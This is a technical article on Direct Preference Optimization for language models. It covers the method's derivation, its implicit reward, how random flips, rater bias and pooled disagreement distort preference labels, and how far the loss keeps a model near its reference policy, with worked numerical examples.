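# Direct Preference Optimization under noisy preference labels: are its fixed reference policy and implicit reward justified?

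## How DPO turns preference labels into a trained model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes large language models on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind assistants such as ChatGPT. In RLHF, developers train a second network to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO doesn't use a separate network for scoring. It calculates a response's score from how far training has raised or lowered the language model's probability of giving that response, relative to a frozen earlier copy of the model.

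People who compare responses make mistakes and disagree with one another, so preference labels usually contain some noise. DPO's fixed reference policy and implicit reward both come from a mathematical derivation that starts with assumptions about how labels arise. How badly noise weakens the case for DPO depends on which of these assumptions each part of the method needs.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

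A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing outputs like this is called a policy. Training on a large body of text produces a model that continues documents. Further training on example prompts with good answers, called supervised fine-tuning, makes it follow instructions. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model normally serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

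A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. The preferred response is written y_w (for "win") and the rejected one y_l (for "lose"). The label is a single bit that records which response the annotator chose, but not how much better it was or how sure the annotator felt.

To get a graded quantity out of such labels, RLHF and DPO both use a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model each response has a reward r(x, y), a single number, and only the difference between two rewards affects the choice:

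P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at a reward difference of 0, about 0.73 at 1 and about 0.88 at 2, and its value at −z is one minus its value at z. Its inverse turns a probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). An 88% preference is odds of roughly 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. The model therefore assumes that the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in reward.

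*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how RLHF uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs r(x, y), by choosing the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. They then adjust the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The usual algorithm for this stage, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs another network to estimate expected future reward, which increases memory use and computation.

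The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the trained policy π and the reference policy π_ref, it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses π produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

### The derivation

The starting point of DPO is the objective of that second stage of RLHF. For each prompt, find the policy π that maximises

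average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is a positive coefficient that sets the price of departing from the reference. This problem has an exact solution:

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π⋆(y|x) is the reference probability π_ref(y|x) multiplied by exp(r(x, y) / β) and divided by a normalising constant Z(x). This constant is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, so the probabilities add up to one. The proof uses this formula to rewrite the objective as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π⋆.

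Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. The exponential factors in the formula are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and after rescaling the optimal probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This policy has an average reward of 1.58 and a penalty of 0.27, so it scores 1.31. Staying at the reference would score 1.00, and always answering A would score 0.90, because putting all the probability on one response carries a penalty of 1.10. With β at 5, the optimal policy would stay close to the reference (0.40, 0.33 and 0.27), while with β at 0.1 it would put nearly all the probability on A.

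For a real language model nobody can compute π⋆ this way, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and error instead. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The intractable constant is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of policies alone:

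P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log(π⋆(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π⋆(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

The last step replaces the unknown π⋆ with a trainable policy π_θ, where θ stands for the network's parameters, and fits it to the labels by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model. The quantity β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of a response. If u, the implicit reward margin, is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, then the DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

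−log σ(u)

The developer trains the model by ordinary gradient descent on this loss, using a fixed set of pairs. This requires no sampling from the model during training and no reward network.

### What the gradient does

For one pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is

−β · σ(−u) · (∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x))

A descent step therefore raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, and the factor σ(−u) scales the step. At the start of training π_θ equals π_ref, so u is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. When u reaches 2, the weight falls to 0.12. A pair that the implicit reward ranks contrary to its label by the same amount (u = −2) has weight 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

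The same factor determines where training settles. Suppose a hundred annotators compare responses A and C from the example, whose rewards differ by 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, about 88 choose A and 12 choose C. Let u now be the margin of A over C, whichever response the annotator chose. Each label for A pushes u up with weight σ(−u), and each label for C pushes it down with weight σ(u). At u = 0, the upward pushes total 44 and the downward pushes 6, so the margin grows. At u = 2, each side totals about 10.5 and the pushes cancel, so the margin settles at the true reward difference. It stops there because twelve annotators chose C; if all hundred had chosen A, no finite margin would minimise the loss.

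### A reward known only up to a constant

At the optimum of the three-response example the implicit rewards differ from the true ones.

| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | −1.31 |

Each implicit reward is the true reward minus 1.31, the value of β log Z(x) for this prompt, so the gaps between responses are preserved but the absolute level is lost. No method could recover that level from comparisons, because adding the same number to every reward for a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They prove that each such class contains exactly one member of the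 form β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), provided that the reference gives every response a probability above zero. Writing the reward this way therefore doesn't limit which preferences or optimal policies it can represent, but comparing implicit rewards across prompts has no clear meaning.

The missing level also explains why a preferred response can become less probable during training, which surprised early users. Response B beats C in 73% of comparisons, yet its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.24 because A gains more than B does. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the implicit reward, averaged over responses drawn from the reference policy, equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This average starts at zero and must turn negative as soon as the two policies differ. In the table it is −0.31. Many developers build the reference by fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone.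 If that fine-tuning closely matches the distribution of those responses, the average is effectively taken over preferred responses, so their probability should fall. In the paper's experiment, which trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell while the margin between them widened. Without the initial fine-tuning, the average showed little trend and the implicit reward of preferred responses stayed above zero.

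That paper also derives the same loss by treating each token as a separate decision, whereas the 2023 derivation treats a whole response as one choice. The implicit reward of a response is then a sum of contributions from its tokens, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

### What the construction takes for granted

The algebra above is sound, but it connects labels to a desirable policy only under five premises.

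DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. This assumption is more restrictive than it looks because reward differences add up. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. The model also rules out circular preferences, and a population made up of groups with conflicting tastes may not fit any single reward.

DPO assumes that labels are faithful draws from those preferences. A label violates this assumption when it differs from the choice the annotator would have made without error, for example after a misreading or a slip of the mouse. The DPO loss has no term for such errors and counts a reversed label as a genuine choice. Disagreement alone does not violate the assumption. The twelve annotators who chose C over A supplied correct data, and the fit depends on them.

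The policy class must include the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove their closed-form solution for a policy that can assign any probability to any response, but a neural network shares its parameters across all prompts and may be unable to fit every preference pair at once.

DPO's results depend on coverage, the extent to which the preference data include the responses that the trained model may produce. Suppose that the dataset for the three-response prompt compares only A with B. The loss then fixes the ratio of their probabilities at about 2.7 to 1 but does not constrain C's probability. A policy with probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0 attains the same minimum as one with 0.07, 0.03 and 0.90. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) compares how DPO and RLHF depend on coverage, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of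 features. For an RLHF method that lowers reward estimates where the data are uncertain, the error bound involves coverage of a single comparison policy. The bound for DPO involves coverage of all policies in the class, and the corresponding constant is often much larger. Both are upper bounds, so they give sufficient conditions for a good result but do not show that DPO must fail when coverage is poorer.

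DPO assumes that keeping the policy close to the reference is desirable. In RLHF, the KL penalty is used for practical reasons, because it stabilises training and stops the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. The derivation of DPO adopts this penalty without arguing that the reference is a good policy to stay close to, or that a particular β gives the penalty the right weight.

### Three senses of "justified"

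Whether DPO is justified depends on whether the goal is exact equivalence to the RLHF optimum, reliable statistical estimation, or good results in practice.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proved that RLHF and DPO reach the same value of the penalised objective under ideal conditions, where data is unlimited, the reward models under consideration include the true reward, and the available policies include the optimal one. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) helps show why the assumption about policies matters. In a simplified setting, RLHF minimises KL(π_θ ‖ π⋆) and DPO minimises KL(π⋆ ‖ π_θ). Both divergences are zero when π_θ = π⋆, so the methods agree if the model can reach π⋆ and may disagree if it cannot.

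*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. It does so only if the reward difference divided by β exceeds the reference gap, which is the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the preferred one. Suppose the reference in the running example gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. The reference gap between A and C would be 2.77, but their reward difference divided by β is only 2. The optimal probabilities would be about 0.23, 0.26 and 0.51, so C, the worst response, would remain the most likely.

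That much is correct, but it does not break the equivalence. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO leaves the RLHF optimum in such cases because slightly raising the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one lowers the DPO loss. Their calculation counts only labels in favour of the preferred response. With only those labels, the loss would fall for any reference policy, including those for which they say the equivalence holds. When the 12% of opposite labels are included, the loss for A and C is lowest at a margin of 2, which is the margin at the skewed optimum. DPO with ideal data would therefore reproduce the RLHF solution, including its bad ranking. The example is evidence against the premise that closeness to the reference is desirable, and it applies equally to RLHF with the same reference and β. The one-label calculation still matters in practice, because a dataset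 with one judgement per pair has no opposing label on that pair to stop the margin from growing.

Even if DPO and RLHF are equivalent with infinite data, they can differ in accuracy when labels are limited and some may be wrong. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features, and the available models can express both the reward and the optimal policy. With n samples, DPO's error is at least of order d/n. Fitting a reward model with a limit on the number of features it may use reduces the error to roughly k log d / n, which is far smaller when few features matter. Part of this advantage comes from a fitting procedure designed to find sparse rewards, so the result does not show that RLHF always needs fewer labels.

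Neither guarantee is necessary for good results in practice, and even both together are not sufficient. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert recalls that the DPO paper came out in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to build open replications of RLHF, and that it took until about autumn to find the data and settings that made DPO work. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it a standard tool of open research.

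*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) first tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, a model continued IMDb film reviews, with positive sentiment as the goal. A sentiment classifier supplied both the reward and the labels, so the labels contained no human error. In the second, the model summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so about 57% of the time. The third task was single-turn dialogue on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The experiments used a β of 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 elsewhere, with little tuning.

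Human judges also compared summaries from DPO and PPO directly, and two judges of the same comparison agreed 65% of the time. Two people would agree about that often if each independently chose the more popular summary with probability 0.77. This figure doesn't measure the quality of the training labels, but it indicates how often people disagree when both responses are competent. The summarisation and dialogue data came from human annotators, so DPO worked despite some natural label noise from the beginning. Rafailov and colleagues did not test deliberately flipped labels, so their results don't show how quickly performance would fall as the share of wrong labels rose.

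## Kinds of preference noise and their effect on the implicit reward

Researchers use "noise" for at least five things: the randomness included in the Bradley–Terry model, random label flips, ambiguous pairs, systematic rater bias, and disagreement between groups whose labels are combined in one dataset. DPO's derivation accounts only for the first. The effect of the others on the implicit reward ranges from almost nothing to reversing the order of the responses.

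### What "noise" refers to

Bradley–Terry randomness is the variation that remains when annotators judge carefully. In the running example, where A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, it accounts for the 12% of annotators who choose C over A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe how such choices could arise. An annotator has a fixed utility for each response, adds a fresh random disturbance to each utility and picks the response with the higher total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities exactly match those of the Bradley–Terry model.

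A random flip reverses a label regardless of what the responses contain. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the standard model of such errors, in which every label has the same flip rate ε, below one half. An annotator who guesses without reading produces this kind of noise, but half of all guesses are right by chance, so if 40% of the labels in a dataset are guesses, the flip rate is 20%.

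An ambiguous pair has a true preference probability close to one half, but the annotation form requires a choice. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared 23 pairs of responses and were free to abstain. They stated an overall preference about 91% of the time, so a form that required a choice would have turned the other 9% into labels too. Even when a form offers a tie, people may not use it. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and an LLM judge decided which of two stories was closer to a reference story and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 meant the two were equally close, but nobody gave that rating.

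Systematic bias pushes labels in one direction whenever a certain feature is present. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common forms: raters find longer answers more helpful, and they prefer fluent answers that are wrong. The bias may also vary with the rater's condition. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) contrasts this possibility with the usual assumption that disagreement is noise around a fixed preference. It is hard to check because the available datasets typically contain just prompts, responses and labels.

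Pooled disagreement arises when a developer merges labels from annotators who want different things. Every label may be right for the person who gave it. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which people's choices depend on something the learning system can't observe. For example, a robot handing someone an object may not know whether that person is left-handed.

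One person can also give conflicting answers to the same question, which differences between people cannot explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such conflicts in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which one annotator had scored two nearly identical items, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these, the prompt and the response were exactly the same. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 to non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion on the matter. For example, one annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration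 comes to mind. For instance, one person gave the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54.

These shares describe only the conflicting scores, and they depend on the researchers' judgement of whether the content gave any basis for an opinion. The distinction is still useful for DPO because a non-attitude is a guess, so it behaves like a flip, while a constructed preference is closer to Bradley–Terry randomness. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, training on that weak preference can be reasonable.

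### How often raters agree

Agreement between raters depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people who had passed attention checks judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. *TaP* (2025) measured agreement on 300 prompts, each with two responses from different language models. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an LLM judge decided whether a response was an instance of a specific violation, which is a narrower task than choosing a favourite.

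| Judgement | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| More persuasive argument (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | Two people | 56% |
| Better summary (Rafailov and colleagues) | Two people | 65% |
| Better response (*TaP*) | Two people | Nearly 80% |
| Better response (*TaP*) | A person and an LLM | Up to 90% |
| Better response (*TaP*) | Two LLMs | Over 90% |
| Rubric violation (*EUDAIMONIA*) | A person and an LLM | 87% |

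Averages like these hide large differences between items. In *JudgeProfile*, agreement on individual pairs ranged from 40% to 100%, although the researchers picked most of the pairs because AI judges disagreed about them. In the story comparisons, the LLM judge agreed with people 93% of the time when its confidence was 5, and no more often than chance when its confidence was 2 or 3.

If two raters independently choose the more popular response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 56% corresponds to a p of 0.67, and agreement of 80% to a p of 0.89. But the second figure could come from raters who make no errors and prefer the more popular response 89% of the time, or from raters who all prefer the same response and mislabel 11% of pairs, so agreement alone can't distinguish Bradley–Terry randomness from label flips. The high agreement between LLMs also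 doesn't show that their labels are accurate, because two judges that both favor long answers will make the same mistakes.

### The margin equals the observed log-odds

Suppose that a share q of the labels on a pair favours response y over y′. If u is the implicit reward margin of y over y′, the average DPO loss on that pair is

−q log σ(u) − (1 − q) log σ(−u)

Its slope with respect to u is σ(u) − q, so the opposing pushes from the two kinds of label cancel where σ(u) equals q:

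u = log(q / (1 − q))

The margin therefore converges to the log-odds of the observed preference, whatever produced that preference. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* for a predictor that can give every pair its own margin. The result holds only with unlimited labels, because a single label on a pair does not bound that pair's margin.

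Under random flips, a label favours y in two cases: the annotator would have chosen y and no flip occurred, or would have chosen y′ and a flip did occur. If η is the true probability of preferring y, these cases have probabilities (1 − ε)η and ε(1 − η), and their sum is

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)η

For η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.74, and the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05, less than half its true size. The margin keeps its sign whenever ε is below ½, because q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½). At ε = ½ the labels carry no information, and above ½ the sign reverses.

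| True margin | Margin at ε = 0.1 | Margin at ε = 0.2 | Margin at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

When a fraction ε of labels are flipped, small margins are multiplied by about 1 − 2ε. Large margins cannot exceed log((1 − ε) / ε), because even a unanimous preference has a fraction ε of its labels flipped. At a flip rate of 20%, a good response and an excellent one have almost the same implicit reward margin over a poor one.

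Label flips don't distort the implicit reward margin for an ambiguous pair. When the true preference probability η is one half, the observed probability q is also one half at every flip rate, so the margin is correctly zero. The harm comes from having too few labels per pair, because DPO treats a single forced choice the same as a unanimous verdict.

The labels on one pair are not enough to determine how much of the shrinkage is due to flips. An observed share of 0.74 is consistent with a true preference of 0.74 and no flips, with 0.8 and a flip rate of 10%, or with 0.9 and a flip rate of 20%. Chowdhury and colleagues call the resulting shift in log-odds a bias and design a loss that removes it, but their correction requires the flip rate as an input.

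The effect of this shrinkage on the trained model depends on β. At the optimum, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is their ratio under the reference policy multiplied by (q / (1 − q)) raised to the power 1/β. When β is 1 and the reference treats the responses equally, a flip rate of 20% reduces a ratio of 9 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. When β is 0.1 instead, the ratio falls from about 3.5 billion to 1 to about 35,000 to 1, and in both cases the model almost never gives the worse response.

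### Flips break the Bradley–Terry model

The results so far treat each pair separately, but an implicit reward has to fit all pairs at once. In the running example, no implicit reward can do this when labels are flipped at a rate of 20%, even though the true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

| Pair | True preference | Observed preference | Observed log-odds | Best-fitting preference |
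|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 0.639 | 0.569 | 0.628 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 0.639 | 0.569 | 0.628 |
| A over C | 0.881 | 0.728 | 0.987 | 0.740 |

If the observed preferences came from a single set of rewards, the log-odds of A over C would be the sum of the other two, about 1.14. The observed log-odds are only 0.987, because flips compress a large margin proportionally more than a small one. A shortfall occurs at any flip rate strictly between zero and one half.

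Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no reward fits the preferences exactly, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives the reward with the smallest average KL divergence between observed and predicted preferences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best rewards for A, B and C are about 0.52, 0 and −0.52. This fit understates the preferences for A over B and B over C, and overstates the preference for A over C, by about one percentage point each.

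With a β of 1, flipped labels lower A's probability from 0.67 to 0.51 and double C's from 0.09 to 0.18. The average true reward drops from 1.58 to 1.33, compared with 1.00 for the reference policy, so the flips remove a little over two-fifths of the gain from clean-label training. Training on clean labels with a β of about 1.9 would have given the same policy, so a developer who can tune β can reverse this part of the damage. With a β of 0.1, the policy barely changes, and A's probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.5%.

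Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences are from fitting any set of rewards with a quantity they call triangle-curl. For three responses to one prompt, they add the observed log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A. Differences between rewards always cancel in this sum, so a nonzero total means that no reward can reproduce all three preferences. In the example, the total is 0.569 + 0.569 − 0.987, or about 0.15. Triangle-curl is the average of the squared total over prompts and random triples of responses. They prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

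They also relate triangle-curl, T, to the DPO loss. Let L be the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, including one that scores each pair separately. The best implicit reward has a loss of at most L + T/24. If all true and predicted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, its loss is also at least L + δ²T/6. A larger network can remove the error from limited capacity, but it cannot reduce the loss below this lower bound.

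In the example, three independent draws from A, B and C are all different with probability 2/9, and the total is zero whenever a response repeats. Triangle-curl is therefore about 0.005, and the theorem limits the excess loss to about 0.0002 nats. Another result in the paper limits how far reward accuracy, measured against the observed preferences, can fall below its maximum. For this excess loss the limit is about two percentage points, but the actual shortfall is zero because the fitted rewards rank all three pairs correctly. Flips violate the Bradley–Terry model, but the violation is very small compared with the shrinkage of the margins.

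Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from real data to future work. This would require comparisons among at least three responses to the same prompt, which a dataset with one pair per prompt lacks. The theorems also assume that no preference is unanimous, because unanimity would make the log-odds infinite.

### Pooled disagreement and cyclic preferences

Disagreement between groups can violate the Bradley–Terry model far more severely. Suppose one annotator ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a preference comes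 from a reward model, in the broadest sense of that term, if and only if it contains no such cycle. The Bradley–Terry model also requires the log-odds of preferring A to C to equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C.

Dong and colleagues analyse the same pattern of pooled preferences. The log-odds around the triangle sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, and triangle-curl is about 0.96, nearly 190 times its value in the flip example. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. DPO then leaves the policy at the reference, no matter how many labels it receives or how small β is. That may be reasonable when a population is evenly split, but it means the reference policy alone determines what the model says.

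Dong and colleagues argue that a richer internal representation can increase excess loss. A network that can't tell A from C has to give them the same reward, so the cycle doesn't appear in its representation, as it does when the network distinguishes all three. They split the excess loss into a part due to lost distinctions and a part due to preferences that no reward can reconcile, and extend the analysis to DPO. In experiments with synthetic data and with ratings of jokes and sushi, the first part fell and the second rose as the representation grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size.

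The split is sound, but it doesn't show that a richer representation raises the lowest achievable loss. A network that can distinguish A from C can still give them equal rewards, so it can fit anything a coarser network can. In the paper's own three-response example, the lowest total loss is the same for both networks. An intermediate optimum must have another cause, such as an imperfect fit or representations that are not strict refinements of one another. For DPO, the safer conclusion is that extra capacity won't remove the loss a cycle causes.

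A minority's labels can also be indistinguishable from annotation errors. Suppose 20% of annotators have exactly the opposite preferences to everyone else. The pooled preference is 0.8η + 0.2(1 − η), which is the flip formula with ε = 0.2. If the dataset doesn't record who gave which label, no statistical test can separate these people from careless annotators. A developer who corrects for a flip rate of 20% would recover the majority's preferences and discard the minority's. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward learning underrepresents smaller groups or treats their preferences as noise.

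Pooling annotators' labels can overrule a majority even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose that 55% of annotators always rank A above B above C, and the other 45% always rank B above C above A. Most annotators prefer A to B, but if each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting rewards place B above A by 0.53, which corresponds to a 63% preference for B. This happens because B wins 72.5% of all its comparisons and A wins only 55%. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the Bradley–Terry optimum ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average position. One could defend B as the better answer, since nobody ranks it last, but a developer would not learn from DPO's derivation that this rule is in force.

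The outcome also depends on which comparisons the developer collects, because the loss weights each pair by its frequency, as Pukdee and colleagues show. If four-fifths of the comparisons were between A and B, A would lead B by 0.08, even though the annotators' opinions are the same in both datasets.

### When noise reverses the order

A distorted reward can still be useful if it ranks responses correctly. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang et al., 2025) proves that a policy optimised for any reward with the correct ranking earns a higher average true reward than the reference policy. The proof assumes that some responses are better than others and that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability.

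Uniform flips below 50% pass this test when the data compare all responses to a prompt equally often. The fitted rewards then rank responses by their average win rates, and flips pull every win rate towards one half without changing their order. When comparisons are sparse, flips can change the ranking. For example, suppose responses D, E, F and G have true rewards of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and the dataset compares only D with G, E with F, and F with G. At a flip rate of 20%, the margin of D over G shrinks from 4 to 1.32. The margins of E over F and of F over G each shrink from 1.5 to 0.80, which puts E about 1.6 above G. The implicit reward now ranks E above D, although D's true reward is one point higher. The margin for every pair in the dataset still has the right sign, and the error appears only between responses that nobody compared directly.

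Random flips also make the order less reliable when there are few labels. If 90% of people prefer one response, a majority of five labels favors the other response less than 1% of the time. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, this happens 11% of the time.

Flips that depend on the direction of the preference can reverse a margin even with unlimited labels. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, give the general formula

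q = (1 − ε₀)η + ε₁(1 − η)

where ε₀ is the flip rate for labels that should favour y and ε₁ is the rate for labels that should favour y′. Suppose that y is the shorter response, and that annotators wrongly reject the shorter response 30% of the time and the longer one 5% of the time. A true preference of 60% for y turns into an observed preference of 44%, and the margin goes from 0.41 to −0.24. A true preference of 90% survives as 63.5%. With these rates, every preference for the shorter response below about 69% changes sign, although both flip rates are well under one half.

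Nishimori and colleagues argue that unequal flip rates are equivalent to a single average rate, because swapping the positions of two responses also swaps the label. This holds if the error depends only on position and responses are placed at random. It does not cover one of their examples, an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. That bias depends on which model wrote the response, so randomizing positions does not average out the errors.

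Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of one-sided error in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points higher on average, on a 100-point scale. Symmetric errors would not normally produce such a gap, though part of it may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether doing so would improve a trained reward model.

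A stable bias can be harder to detect than random errors, because the biased choices may fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Suppose that C in the running example is much longer than A and B, and that annotators behave as if its length were worth an extra 2.5 points of reward. Their choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 2, 1 and 2.5 for A, B and C. Triangle-curl is zero and the DPO loss reaches its theoretical minimum, even though the implicit reward ranks C, the worst response, first.

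Some synthetic datasets fit the Bradley–Terry model by design. Pukdee and colleagues prove that preferences fit the model whenever one generator supplies the preferred responses and another independently supplies the rejected ones. The reward of a response is then the log of the ratio between the two generators' probabilities of producing it. This reward measures how typical the response is of the favoured generator, so if that generator writes more, longer responses tend to receive higher rewards.

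Lowering β makes this kind of bias worse. When flips only shrink the margins, a small β restores most of the lost preference for A. In the length example, however, the trained model's probability of giving C, the worst of the three responses, rises from 0.55 when β is 1 to over 0.99 when β is 0.1.

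## Whether the DPO loss keeps the model close to its reference

RLHF and DPO start from the same penalised objective, but only RLHF computes the KL penalty during training. An RLHF run samples responses from the current model and lowers the score of any response that has become much more probable than it was under the reference policy. DPO samples no responses, and the reference policy enters its loss only through the implicit reward margins of the pairs in the dataset, so the loss can keep the model close to the reference only through those margins.

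A margin of u means that training has shifted the natural-log probability of the preferred response, relative to the rejected one, by u/β. So β controls the departure from the reference if the margin that minimizes the loss is finite and the margins in the dataset determine the probabilities of all other responses. Realistic data can violate either condition.

### One label per pair

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when everybody prefers y to y′, the best margin is infinite, so the optimal policy never produces y′, whatever the value of β.

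Small samples of preference labels are often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y, three independent labels all agree 52% of the time. In a dataset with one label per pair, the observed preference is 0 or 1 for every pair. With unlimited labels, the margin would settle at the log-odds of 80%, which is 1.39, but with one label it can grow without limit.

A wrong label has the same effect as a right one. If the better response is truly preferred 80% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, unlimited labels on each pair would still give every margin the correct sign. With one label per pair, every margin grows without limit, 68% of them in favour of the better response and 32% in favour of the worse one.

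Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three responses, using one label for each of the three pairs, and the labels gave a consistent ranking. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated the experiment ten times. DPO ended with essentially all its probability on the top response at every β they tried.

Before that limit, a larger β slows the drift from the reference but doesn't stop it. In gradient descent with a small fixed step size on one pair whose log-probabilities can move freely, a run long enough to produce a shift of 46 nats at a β of 0.1 produces only about 9 nats at a β of 1. Doubling the length of the run adds another 7 nats in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

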